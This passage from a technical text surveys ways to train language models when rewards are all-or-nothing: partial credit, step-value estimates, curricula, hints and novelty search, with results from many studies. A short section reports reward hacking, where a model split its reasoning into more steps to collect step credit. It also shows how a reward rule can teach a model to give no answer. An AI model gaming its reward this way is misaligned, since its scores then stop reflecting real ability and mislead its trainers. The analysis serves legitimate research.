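The all-or-nothing reward favours A, the better approach for someone who needs working programs, while the plain fraction of tests passed favours B. If a model starts by using each approach half the time, its pass rate is 15%, and training on the fraction would push that towards zero.

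A large enough bonus for complete success restores the right order, but how large it must be depends on the policies. If A succeeds with probability p and B always passes a fraction f of the tests, the bonus must exceed f/p − 1. This threshold is 1 in the example, but it would be 11 if A succeeded only 5% of the time. The designer rarely knows p and f in advance.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if every attempt in a group fails, multiplying the partial credit by a hundredth leaves the advantages practically unchanged. Giving partial credit a small weight therefore makes it unimportant only in groups that contain a complete success. Its influence in all-failure groups is useful when programs that pass more tests are closer to working, but it can also pull the model towards B's approach as strongly as it would with a large weight.

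How well the fraction of tests passed measures progress depends on the tests. If a program passes each of ten tests independently with probability 0.6, it has a 0.6% chance of passing all ten. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises that chance to 35%, so learning to pass more tests leads to complete solutions. But if the task is to answer yes or no, and the correct answer is "no" in six of the ten tests, a program that always prints "no" passes 60% of them without being any closer to a solution.

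### A warm-up on tests, then full passes

Using partial credit only at the start is one way to get its benefit without keeping its preference for B. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have learned the solutions beforehand.

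In the main experiment, the factory had to accept exactly those robots whose tape contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. If the problems are equally hard, these 12,800 failures rule out a pass rate much above one in 4,000, but not a smaller nonzero rate.

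Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full passes only | No progress |
| Fraction of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with full passes below 0.01% |
| Fraction of tests first, then full passes only | About 450 more steps with full passes below 1%, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

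The per-test reward alone hardly ever produced a working factory, but it trained the model to the point where full passes occasionally happened. At a rate of 0.01%, with 768 attempts per training step, a full pass would occur about once every 13 steps, which is rare but enough for the full-pass reward to have successes to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise *grokking*, a term from work on networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right, and interpret it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. But policy-gradient training can produce a curve like this without any such moment. In the softmax policy described earlier, if there is one correct output and no wrong output is common, the pass rate p grows at a rate of about $p^2(1-p)^2$. Going from 0.01% to 1% then takes about 90 times as long as going from 1% to 50%. A language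 model doesn't follow this formula exactly, but training that starts from a very low pass rate should show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

The flat stretch became shorter when the system saved successful attempts and included as many as three of them in later groups for the same problem. The model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because the saved attempts came from an earlier version of the model.

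This experiment bears on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it couldn't already do. After training, the model solved every test problem within the same number of attempts that had produced no solutions before. Lucky guessing is also a less likely explanation than it would be for numerical answers, because a factory has to pass a whole set of tests. The experiment covers only one family of artificial puzzles, but Sun and colleagues report similar jumps with other models and tasks.

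The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the per-test score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a factory that passed every test. A factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests that expect a rejection, so a model can improve its per-test score at first without learning to sort robots. The method needs tests that a partly correct program passes more often than a worthless one does.

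A warm-up is not always necessary. In another set of tasks, the model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside moving boxes, and it could already solve some of the easiest ones. Sun and colleagues rewarded it only for full passes from the beginning. The pass rate stayed near zero for about 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%. They found that a short warm-up still makes training faster and smoother on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds.

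### Estimating the value of a step

Mathematical solutions don't come with a test for every line, so a process reward needs some other way to score the steps. People can label them, or a second model can learn to imitate such labels. A third method uses only the answer-checker. It cuts a solution at some point, has the model finish it several times from there, and counts how many of these *continuations* reach the right answer. If k continuations from a partial solution earn $R_1, \dots, R_k$, its estimated value is

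$$\hat{V} = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_k}{k}.$$

The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a version that cuts each solution at five points into six segments and usually samples four continuations from each cut to estimate the value there. Suppose the estimated value is 0.5 at the start and 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at the five cuts, and the final answer is wrong. The six segments then earn 0, 0.25, 0, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. The fourth segment, where the solution probably went wrong, gets most of the blame, and the second gets some credit even though the attempt failed.

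Crediting each step with the change in estimated value is potential-based shaping with that value as the potential, so the credits add up to the final verdict minus the starting value. In their paper on verifying steps, Jia and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy writes the continuations, as long as the estimates are accurate. Rewarding the value itself can favour a worse policy, as rewarding position instead of progress did in the corridor example.

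Estimates from four continuations are crude. If a step leaves a partial solution's true value at 0.5, separate estimates from before and after the step will differ 73% of the time, so the step will usually get undeserved credit or blame. These errors tend to average out over many steps. Singh and colleagues found that they accounted for only 4% of the mean square of the training update.

The larger problem for hard tasks is that each continuation is itself an all-or-nothing attempt. If every continuation fails, all the estimated values are 0, and so are the differences between them. A group of eight attempts, with five cuts per attempt and four continuations per cut, produces 160 continuations. If each continuation succeeds with probability 0.001, all 160 fail in 85% of groups.

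Continuing from a partial solution helps only if the partial solution is much more likely to succeed than a fresh start. In the lock, a coin-tossing policy that has the first ten switches right gets the other ten right once in 1,024 tries, so four continuations almost always fail. With the first 18 right, the chance is one in four, and four continuations would usually include a success, but the policy gets that far only once in 262,144 attempts. Continuations therefore give information about the last few steps of a solution the policy nearly has, but very little about the early steps of one it never finishes.

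### Rewarding the correct part of a failed solution

A separate model that judges steps directly can give credit even when no continuation would succeed. Liu and colleagues use such a model only to find the first wrong step. A correct solution still earns a reward of 1, while a failed one earns a smaller reward α, normally 0.5, at the end of the steps before the error. Every token in those steps then has a value of α, and every later token has a value of 0. The method computes advantages by averaging these values over the tokens of each attempt and subtracting the group's mean.

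If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each with a correct opening covering 34% of its length, the average value is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17. Tokens in the openings then get an advantage of 0.33, and later tokens get −0.17. Ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0. If four of the eight attempts succeed, the group's mean rises to 0.585. The correct openings of the failed attempts then get −0.085, a slight penalty, and the rest of their tokens get −0.585. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues raise these negative advantages for correct openings to zero.

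This reward works like LeadingOnes, the test function that counts correct bits up to the first mistake. Liu and colleagues prove a similar speed-up for an idealised problem in which a solution is a path of $H$ steps through a tree and correct paths are rare. The number of samples needed grows almost as fast as $2^H$ when training on final answers alone, but only about as fast as $H$ with credit for correct openings. A real step-scoring model makes mistakes, so the practical gain should be smaller.

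Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others that also use step scores but give every token in an attempt the same number. The next table gives the average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics problems, in percent.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer mixed with the average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
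| Failures scored by their share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Correct opening of each failure | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Rewarding correct openings improved scores by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO. The methods that assigned a single number to each attempt also used information about the steps, but they did worse than GRPO in five of six cases. This suggests that the information helps most when it changes the credit each step receives. The gains are modest, and the models could already solve some of the problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the method helps when nearly every attempt fails.

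The scoring model has seven billion parameters and lengthens each training step by only about 10%. This method requires a model already trained to judge mathematical steps reliably. Sampling continuations avoids that requirement but uses far more computation.

### What continuations cost

The amount of extra text grows with the number of cuts. With five cuts and four continuations from each, the model writes 20 continuations per attempt. A continuation is on average about half as long as a full solution, so the 20 together use as many tokens as ten more attempts. That is about 91% of the total, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured. A solution with 30 cuts and eight continuations from each would need about as much extra text as 120 more attempts.

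Papers on process rewards often compare methods after the same number of updates, which ignores how many tokens each update requires. Singh and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of generated tokens, in experiments totalling 1,668 runs on six small models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and a budget of 12.25 million tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the method with continuations made 50. The method with continuations was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points behind after equal numbers of tokens.

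Counting tokens overstates the disadvantage, because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and doesn't train on them. For the same number of tokens, GRPO took about three times as long. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal training time, although they had not planned to. The next table gives the difference in accuracy from GRPO for twelve further pairs of runs.

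| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

Fewer continuations did better at both, but none of these settings matched GRPO. At equal tokens, the method with four continuations also fell 8 to 10 points behind on three Qwen3 models. In a small pilot, training on the continuations as well as scoring them recovered 7.7 points, because the model then learned from text that the method otherwise discards.

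Step credits can also look right on a single batch and still lower accuracy over a training run. In another study with equal numbers of updates, adding step credits with a low weight changed accuracy by no more than three points, while a high weight lowered it by 12.4 points. With the high weight, the step credits still pointed in almost the same direction as a separate estimate of what would improve accuracy, even while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised the step reward.

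These results are strong evidence against sampling continuations when small models train on problems they can already solve fairly often. GRPO then gets plenty of mixed groups, so 584 updates that each take little compute help more than 50 that each use more information. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where every attempt fails in most groups. Those groups would give GRPO no training signal, though most continuations would fail there too.

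### Partial credit that rewards the wrong thing

Partial credit can also lead to reward hacking, as Liu and colleagues found with their own method. They had the model number its steps, and their system treated everything before the first wrong step as correct. The model learned to split its reasoning into more and more steps. If a long step contains a mistake, the whole step counts as wrong, but if the model divides it into ten short ones, several of them may earn credit. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the end of the correct part, which removed most of the benefit of splitting the step that went wrong. Other methods might need a different fix, because this one depends on how the system recognises steps.

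A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to stop answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A model that is right 30% of the time averages −0.4 if it always answers, so if it can't tell which answers are right, it does better by never answering. In general, with a penalty of c, answering scores better on average than not answering only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). If the model learns never to answer, every attempt scores 0, and training stalls. A designer can prevent this by penalizing missing answers more than wrong ones.

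*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses a reward with this safeguard. It gives −1.5 for a wrong number and −2.5 for a missing one. But it gives 3 for an exact answer and 0.9 for a number within 10% of it, which recreates the choice between policies A and B. A model that always estimates within 10% averages 0.9. A model that tries for the exact answer, and is far off whenever it fails, must be right more than 53% of the time to do better. This reward can therefore favour estimating over calculating on grade-school word problems, which require an exact answer.

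Ahmadi and colleagues then searched for better rewards automatically. They had Kimi K2, a large language model, write 50 small programs in five rounds of ten, each scoring some feature of a solution. For each program, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps with the program's score added to the basic rewards. They ranked the results by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and showed the ranking to Kimi K2 before the next round.

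The basic rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. The ten candidates in the first round averaged slightly less, 0.596, and those in the fifth averaged 0.632. The model trained with the best combination scored 0.795 and got 66% of the problems right. The model trained with five rewards drawn at random scored 0.047, which would mean it got about 2% of the problems right if F1 and accuracy are related as they are for the best combination.

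Ahmadi and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that their ranking produced the improvement, because just adding more rewards didn't help. One random set is weak evidence for that, but it does show that added rewards can ruin training that works without them. The system added the scores together without weighting them. Its automatic checks confirmed that each program returned a number for every solution, but not that the numbers were small compared with the 3 points for a right answer. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the rewards by their results on the same test problems they used for the final scores.

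Developers who refuse partial credit for fear of reward hacking avoid these failures, but their models learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues' two-stage method is a compromise that rewards each passed test during a warm-up and then rewards only full passes. The model can still exploit the per-test score during the warm-up, but anything it learns that doesn't lead to full passes stops earning reward afterward.

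## Curricula that begin with easier tasks

The methods described so far change the reward for a hard task. A *curriculum* keeps the all-or-nothing reward and changes the tasks until some attempts succeed. For example, an agent that has to find its way out of large mazes could train on small mazes first. It could also train in a large maze from a starting point near the exit, and move the start back as it improves. Or it could start at the entrance with part of the route marked on a map. None of these changes alters the verifier, so the agent still gets no reward for coming close. The designer has to find tasks that the agent can sometimes do and that teach it something it needs for the hard task.

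### Four methods that never left zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, always failed. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, counting the central node. It must write the path from the centre to a named node at the tip of one branch. It can reason at length first, but only the exact path earns the reward.

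A model that picked a branch at random and copied out its nodes correctly would succeed one time in ten. The base model never received a reward during training, so it probably struggled at first more with following a long branch without a mistake than with choosing the right branch.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on this task:

- Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.
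- VinePPO, which credits each step with the change in value that continuations reveal.
- Rewarding Progress, which gets its step credits from the continuations of a second policy.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for at least one success in N attempts and should encourage variety.

All four methods stayed at zero on the large graphs. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress take about five times as long per update, so the researchers trained them about five times as long, but they still scored zero. All four methods did learn the task on small graphs with three branches of length three, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, so the implementations worked when there were some successes to learn from. On the large graphs, step credits gave no signal because every continuation failed, as expected from the arithmetic of continuations.

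Prakash and Buvanesh then tried more capable second policies in Rewarding Progress. One solved about 65% of the large graphs and another about 85%, and their continuations produced nonzero credits for roughly 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. The model in training still never solved a large graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the second policies were too different from the model in training.

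Best-of-N-aware training gives failures a very large weight when failure is almost certain, and these large negative updates made the model repeat itself. A stronger KL penalty kept the responses normal but didn't produce any successes.

### What each set of easy graphs taught

Plain Dr. GRPO solved the large graphs once the researchers changed the training data to an equal mix of large graphs and graphs with five branches of length five. Two other sets of easy graphs, mixed in the same proportion, didn't help.

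| Easy graphs in the mixture | Large graphs | What the model's written reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Solved | (not described for this mixture) |
| Two branches of length five | Not solved | It often explored two branches and then answered |
| Five branches of length two | Not solved | It looked the answer up in the list and never backtracked |
| All three sets | Solved | (not described for this mixture) |

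In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, the average for a model that solves every easy graph and no large one.

Training on graphs with two branches can't teach a model to check a third, because searching only two branches earns the same reward of 1 on every such graph as a full search. Only the full search would also work on the large graphs. When the branches have length two, the destination is next to the centre, so the correct path is just the two nodes given in the question, and a model can get full marks without following any links. Graphs with five branches of length five are still small enough for the model to solve sometimes, but it earns more reward on them if it follows links and tries another branch after a wrong one.

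A curriculum therefore supplies early successes and also determines which strategies earn reward early in training, and the model brings those strategies to the hard task. The written reasoning explains only part of the failure, though. A model that followed two of the ten branches correctly would find the destination at least 20% of the time, which would give it plenty of rewarded attempts to learn from. The model trained on two-branch graphs must therefore have made other mistakes on the large ones too.

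The helper with 65% accuracy had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five. Training on these easy graphs was enough to raise the base model's accuracy from zero to that level, before it had trained on any large graph.

It is hard to know in advance which easy set will work, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every difficulty available. When they mixed all three easy sets and the large graphs in equal parts, the training reward rose to 1.0. They didn't have to schedule the tasks, because the large graphs contribute nothing to the update until the model starts to solve them, and the easy ones stop contributing once the model always solves them. The drawback is that the system makes many attempts on graphs the model can't yet learn from.

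The result comes from one artificial task and one small model, and the researchers leave open how far it extends to mathematics or programming. Their method also requires the model to succeed at least sometimes on the easiest tasks.

### Learning backwards from the end

Starting nearer the goal can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, and only one sequence of choices earns the reward. A learner that starts at the first step and chooses at random needs an average of $2^{20}$ attempts, or about a million, to earn it.

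Now suppose the designer makes the first 19 choices correctly and leaves only the last one to the learner. The learner succeeds half the time, so it needs two tries on average. Once it has learned that choice, the designer makes only the first 18, and the learner needs another two tries on average to discover the one new choice. Learning all 20 choices this way takes about 40 tries, because the tries needed for each choice add up instead of multiplying.

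The saving depends on moving the start back gradually:

| Steps added at each stage | Stages | Average tries per stage | Total tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

These figures assume that the learner always gets a learned step right. If it does so only nine times in ten, the total for single steps rises from 40 to about 130, still far below a million.

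A curriculum of easier instances can also start with one that is too hard. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes six automatically generated environments of increasing complexity. An agent trained directly on the hardest never succeeded. Agents that started with any of the first four environments and worked upwards all reached 100% on the hardest, while an agent that started with the fifth stayed at 0%. Starting with the easiest environment brought no extra benefit in this case, but at least one stage had to be easy enough for the agent to learn.

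In the 20-step example, someone has to know the correct early choices to make them for the learner. Many physical tasks don't require this knowledge, because the finished state is easy to arrange even when nobody knows how the learner could reach it.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this observation. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot arm has to place a ring on a peg. Random movements almost never succeed. If the arm is rewarded for bringing the ring closer to the peg, it learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. But a designer can easily start the simulation with the ring already in place.

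The method makes short random movements from the finished state and records where they lead. It trains the arm to reach the goal from these nearby starts, then keeps those from which the arm succeeds sometimes but not always. It finds the next batch of starts by moving randomly from the ones it kept, so the region from which the arm can reach the goal grows outwards. The method varies the motor commands because any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible. Changing the joint angles directly, even slightly, could put the arm inside another object.

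Florensa and colleagues list three conditions. The designer must be able to restart the system in any chosen state and must know at least one state in which the task is complete, and random actions must be able to take the system from the goal to the starting states and back. The last condition rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as baking a cake.

The starts the method generates can also be unrepresentative. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that this can make a policy overfit to certain starts or slow the expansion. To address this, they train several learners in parallel and periodically exchange the networks that estimate how good each state is.

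A recorded demonstration removes the need to work backwards at random. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen used one to train an agent on a video game in which the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key, the first thing that earns points. They started the agent one jump away from the key. Once it succeeded often enough, they moved the start a little further back along the recording, to halfway up a ladder, and so on to the beginning of the game. The agent eventually reached the key by itself. It used the recording only for starting points and learned from its own moves.

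If the real task can begin in many different ways, training only from recorded states leaves out some of its starting states. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) adds a second phase to cover them. After learning backwards from a few demonstrations, the agent trains from the task's ordinary starting states, with more practice on those at the edge of its ability. The two phases together needed fewer demonstrations than the backward phase alone.

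### Replaying part of the model's own attempts

Restarting a language model partway through a task is easy because its state is just the text so far. *Prefix Sampling*, which Zhu and colleagues based on their argument for a 50% pass rate, takes its starting points from the model's own attempts.

The model first makes eight attempts at a task. If only one or two succeed, the system replays the beginning of a successful attempt and has the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the beginning of a failed attempt, and the model has to recover from a poor start. The system adjusts the replayed share of the attempt separately for each of these four success counts, changing it by five percentage points whenever the average pass rate of the continuations is more than three points from 50%. The training update applies only to the continuation, not to the replayed text. For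 programming tasks, the system reruns the saved commands to restore the state of the files.

The next table compares Prefix Sampling with ordinary training. The scores are from the training step at which Prefix Sampling did best, and the times are how long each method took to reach about the ordinary run's best score.

| Model and test | Ordinary score | Prefix Sampling score | Ordinary time | Prefix Sampling time |
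|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 24.7% | 29.5% | 133 hours | 66 hours |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 36.8% | 42.2% | 268 hours | 173 hours |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 66.2% | 50 hours | 30 hours |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 45 hours | 37 hours |

The scores overstate the method's advantage because the ordinary runs had not reached their best. The 14-billion-parameter model later reached 27.4% with ordinary training, which cuts the gap from 4.7 points to 2.1. The saving in time is the stronger result, but the scores average repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so chance variation in training could explain part of the difference.

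On the four-billion-parameter model, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its peak training score. Replaying a fixed half of an attempt cut this to 131 steps, and adjusting the replayed length cut it to 110. When the method helped with hard tasks but didn't handicap easy ones, training took 186 steps, so much of the speed-up came from making easy tasks harder.

Prefix Sampling speeds up learning when successes are rare, but it can't restart a run that has stalled completely. It discards groups in which all eight attempts fail, since they contain no successful beginning to replay, so the first success has to come from another source.

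### Hints from a stronger model

A stronger model can make hard problems easier by supplying part of the solution. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) studied 147 problems that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all of 64 attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, the vast majority gave no training signal throughout training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, then wrote step-by-step solutions. The small model received the first part of a solution as a hint and wrote a complete solution of its own. With these hints, the problems began to produce nonzero advantages.

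A problem can still be solvable after 64 failed attempts. Given eight new attempts at each such problem, the small model solved about 2.2% of them, which would be one success in about 360 attempts if the problems were equally hard. With the hints, training didn't have to wait for those rare successes.

After a replayed beginning, the model writes only the remaining steps, and its update excludes the replayed ones. With a hint, the model writes every step itself, but it can come to depend on the hint. Because the hint won't be there when someone uses the model, a designer has to shorten it as training goes on.

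A hint can also be an easier problem. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 hard mathematics problems that a model never solved, and used verified solutions from stronger models to identify the abilities each one requires. It found that giving the model a simpler subproblem that uses one of these abilities can greatly improve its results on the original. With this kind of help in its context, the model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. These figures measure what the model can do with help. The help depends on already having a solution to the hard problem, and a subproblem taken from that solution may give part of it away.

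### Raising the difficulty in stages

Evolutionary searches used curricula well before language models did. In 1997 Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control a simulated hunter that had to catch moving prey. When they evolved networks on the full task from the start, the search often settled on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, that helped a little but would not work in new surroundings. They then started with prey that was easy to catch and made the task harder in stages.

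A population that has adapted to one stage often consists of near-copies, so selection has little variation to act on in the next. Gomez and Miikkulainen dealt with this by evolving modifications to the best network from the previous stage. Their staged search produced more effective and more general behaviour than direct evolution, which started with a task that was too hard and produced a narrow trick. In the star graphs, a narrow trick came from starting with tasks that were too easy.

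Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a curriculum around a single hard problem (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. AlphaProof receives −1 for each proof step, which ranks short proofs above long ones, but it gets no credit for an almost complete proof. Its main training used about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Badly translated problems are still usable, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove each statement.

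If a long search fails to solve a new problem, AlphaProof generates variants of it, such as simplifications and generalizations, and trains on those along with the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, including the hardest of the competition, after two to three days of training on each. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

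| Method | Computing per problem (days or hours on one chip) | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that the variants often led to proofs that more search alone would not have found. The table doesn't provide enough evidence for this, because the method in the last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. If longer searches had kept improving at the rate seen between two minutes and 12 hours, they would have reached about 56% and 53% with the same computing. Search might well have levelled off before then, but a fair test would give both methods equal computing.

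### Choosing the difficulty automatically

A program can measure a problem's difficulty, though designers often rely on their own judgment. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines difficulty by the current policy's pass rate on the problem and estimates that rate from a group of attempts. The policy then trains on five bands of difficulty in turn. Under this definition, the difficulty of the same problem changes as the policy trains.

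Small groups of attempts give only rough estimates of a problem's pass rate. A problem with a 5% pass rate produces eight failures in a row 66% of the time, so a single group of eight often can't distinguish it from an impossible one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce the computation needed for measurement. SPEED-RL makes a few trial attempts at each problem and uses its remaining attempts on those of moderate difficulty. GRESO learns to skip problems whose attempts have recently all scored the same. DOTS measures a sample of problems and estimates the others from their similarity to the sample.

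Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, measure difficulty using a series of increasingly able models. They look for problems that get steadily easier as the models improve, and report that training on these from easy to hard is the most efficient way to bring a model up to the next level. If weak and strong models fail a problem equally often, it may be badly worded or a matter of luck, which you couldn't tell from its pass rate alone.

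The order of tasks matters less when the model can already do some of the hard ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model first on logic puzzles about two or three people, then on puzzles about four or five. Average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when easy and hard puzzles were mixed from the start. The order therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

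It also isn't clear how closely the easy tasks need to be related to the hard ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared chains of programming problems, in which the easy, medium and hard versions derive from one another, with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains helped modestly when training switched abruptly from one level to the next, and less consistently when it moved gradually or mixed all levels. Neither this comparison nor the one with logic puzzles tests the case where the model fails every hard task. That was the case in the star graphs, where the choice of easy tasks decided the outcome.

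### Models that write their own tasks

If no easier version of a task exists, a model may be able to write one. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early form of this idea, in which one model proposes goals for an agent and another predicts how much reward the agent would earn on each. The predictions help to avoid goals the agent cannot reach.

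In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a proposer writes optimization problems, each with a story, a mathematical formulation and a program. The current solver makes eight attempts at each, and the system keeps a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Half of the solver's training comes from problems it solved once or twice, 30% from those it solved three to six times, and 20% from those it solved seven times.

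*Question Begets Question* (2026) compares ways to choose the existing problems that a model uses as seeds for new ones. In the main version, the seeds are competition problems that the model solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, and the model writes variants of them. The researchers repeated the process with harder seeds, solved in 1 to 7 of 16 attempts, and with a mixture of both. Neither matched the gain of the main version. Accuracy with harder seeds peaked midway and then fell, while accuracy with mixed seeds peaked early at 13.33%.

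The proposed explanation is that variants of hard problems mostly remain too hard, so all the attempts at them fail. This is consistent with the self-play system's preference for hard problems, because that system tests every new problem on the solver and discards the ones it never solves. Each hard problem it keeps has therefore been solved at least once. A pass rate measured on a seed problem is much weaker evidence that the solver can solve its variants.

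Self-generated tasks carry the same risk as the two-branch graphs. Filtering them by pass rate guarantees a training signal but doesn't check that they teach anything the target task requires, and a model that writes problems without a target may drift towards ones that are convenient to write. Some systems described by Yu and colleagues limit this drift by basing new tasks on failures. WEBRL, which trains models to use websites, writes variations on tasks the model has just failed, and SwS writes problems on topics where accuracy stays low.

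### Forgetting, and tasks with no easier version

A learner that moves on to harder tasks can lose the ability to do the earlier ones. This is especially damaging in a reverse curriculum, because an attempt that starts far from the goal still has to pass through the states near it. Florensa and colleagues therefore store old starting states and mix some of them into every round. Mixing all difficulties from the beginning also preserves earlier abilities, because a mastered task provides a signal again as soon as some attempts at it fail.

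Too much practice on old tasks may also slow a model's progress on harder ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* cites evidence that this can happen when a model trains on problems it can already solve. The right amount of old material to keep probably has to be found by experiment for each task.

Training on easier versions of a task doesn't always help. Opening locks with five switches teaches a learner nothing about the combination of a particular lock with 20, because the combinations are unrelated. Starting with 15 of the 20 switches already set correctly would help, but whoever set them would have to know most of the combination. In mathematics, a simpler problem often calls for the same techniques as a harder one, and AlphaProof's use of variants depends on that. It may have failed on the two combinatorics problems because their variants had too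 little in common with them, or because the variants were also too hard. The published results aren't enough to tell which.

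## Exploration bonuses, novelty search and learning from failed attempts

Robots that fail to leave a maze end up in different places. An all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, but a search can use these differences even if nobody can supply an easier task or partial credit. It can favour attempts that do something new, treat a failure as a success at a different goal, or use a written comment on what went wrong.

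### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe *novelty search*, an evolutionary method in which selection favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer supplies a *behaviour measure*, which summarises each run as a list of numbers. For a maze robot, it can be the coordinates of the robot's final position. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours,

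$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the i-th most similar behaviour in the current population and an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are 2, 4 and 6 units away, the novelty is 4. The most novel candidates reproduce, and the search checks the task's own reward only to know when to stop. The best k depends on the task. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used 15 neighbours in most of its mazes but ten in the hardest.

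Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes with dead ends near the goal. They compared novelty search with random selection and with a fitness function that rewarded robots for ending a short straight-line distance from the goal. A run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| What selection favours | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| New final positions | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
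| Final positions close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested an average of 18,274 robots before finding a solution, while search guided by the distance score tested 56,334. The hard maze requires a robot to move away from the goal before reaching it, so the distance score kept leading the search into dead ends.

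The distance score is deceptive, not all-or-nothing. But the random-selection runs show roughly how search would perform with an all-or-nothing fitness, because selection would be random until a robot reached the goal. With those runs as the baseline, novelty search raised the number of successful runs in the hard maze from 4 to 39 out of 40.

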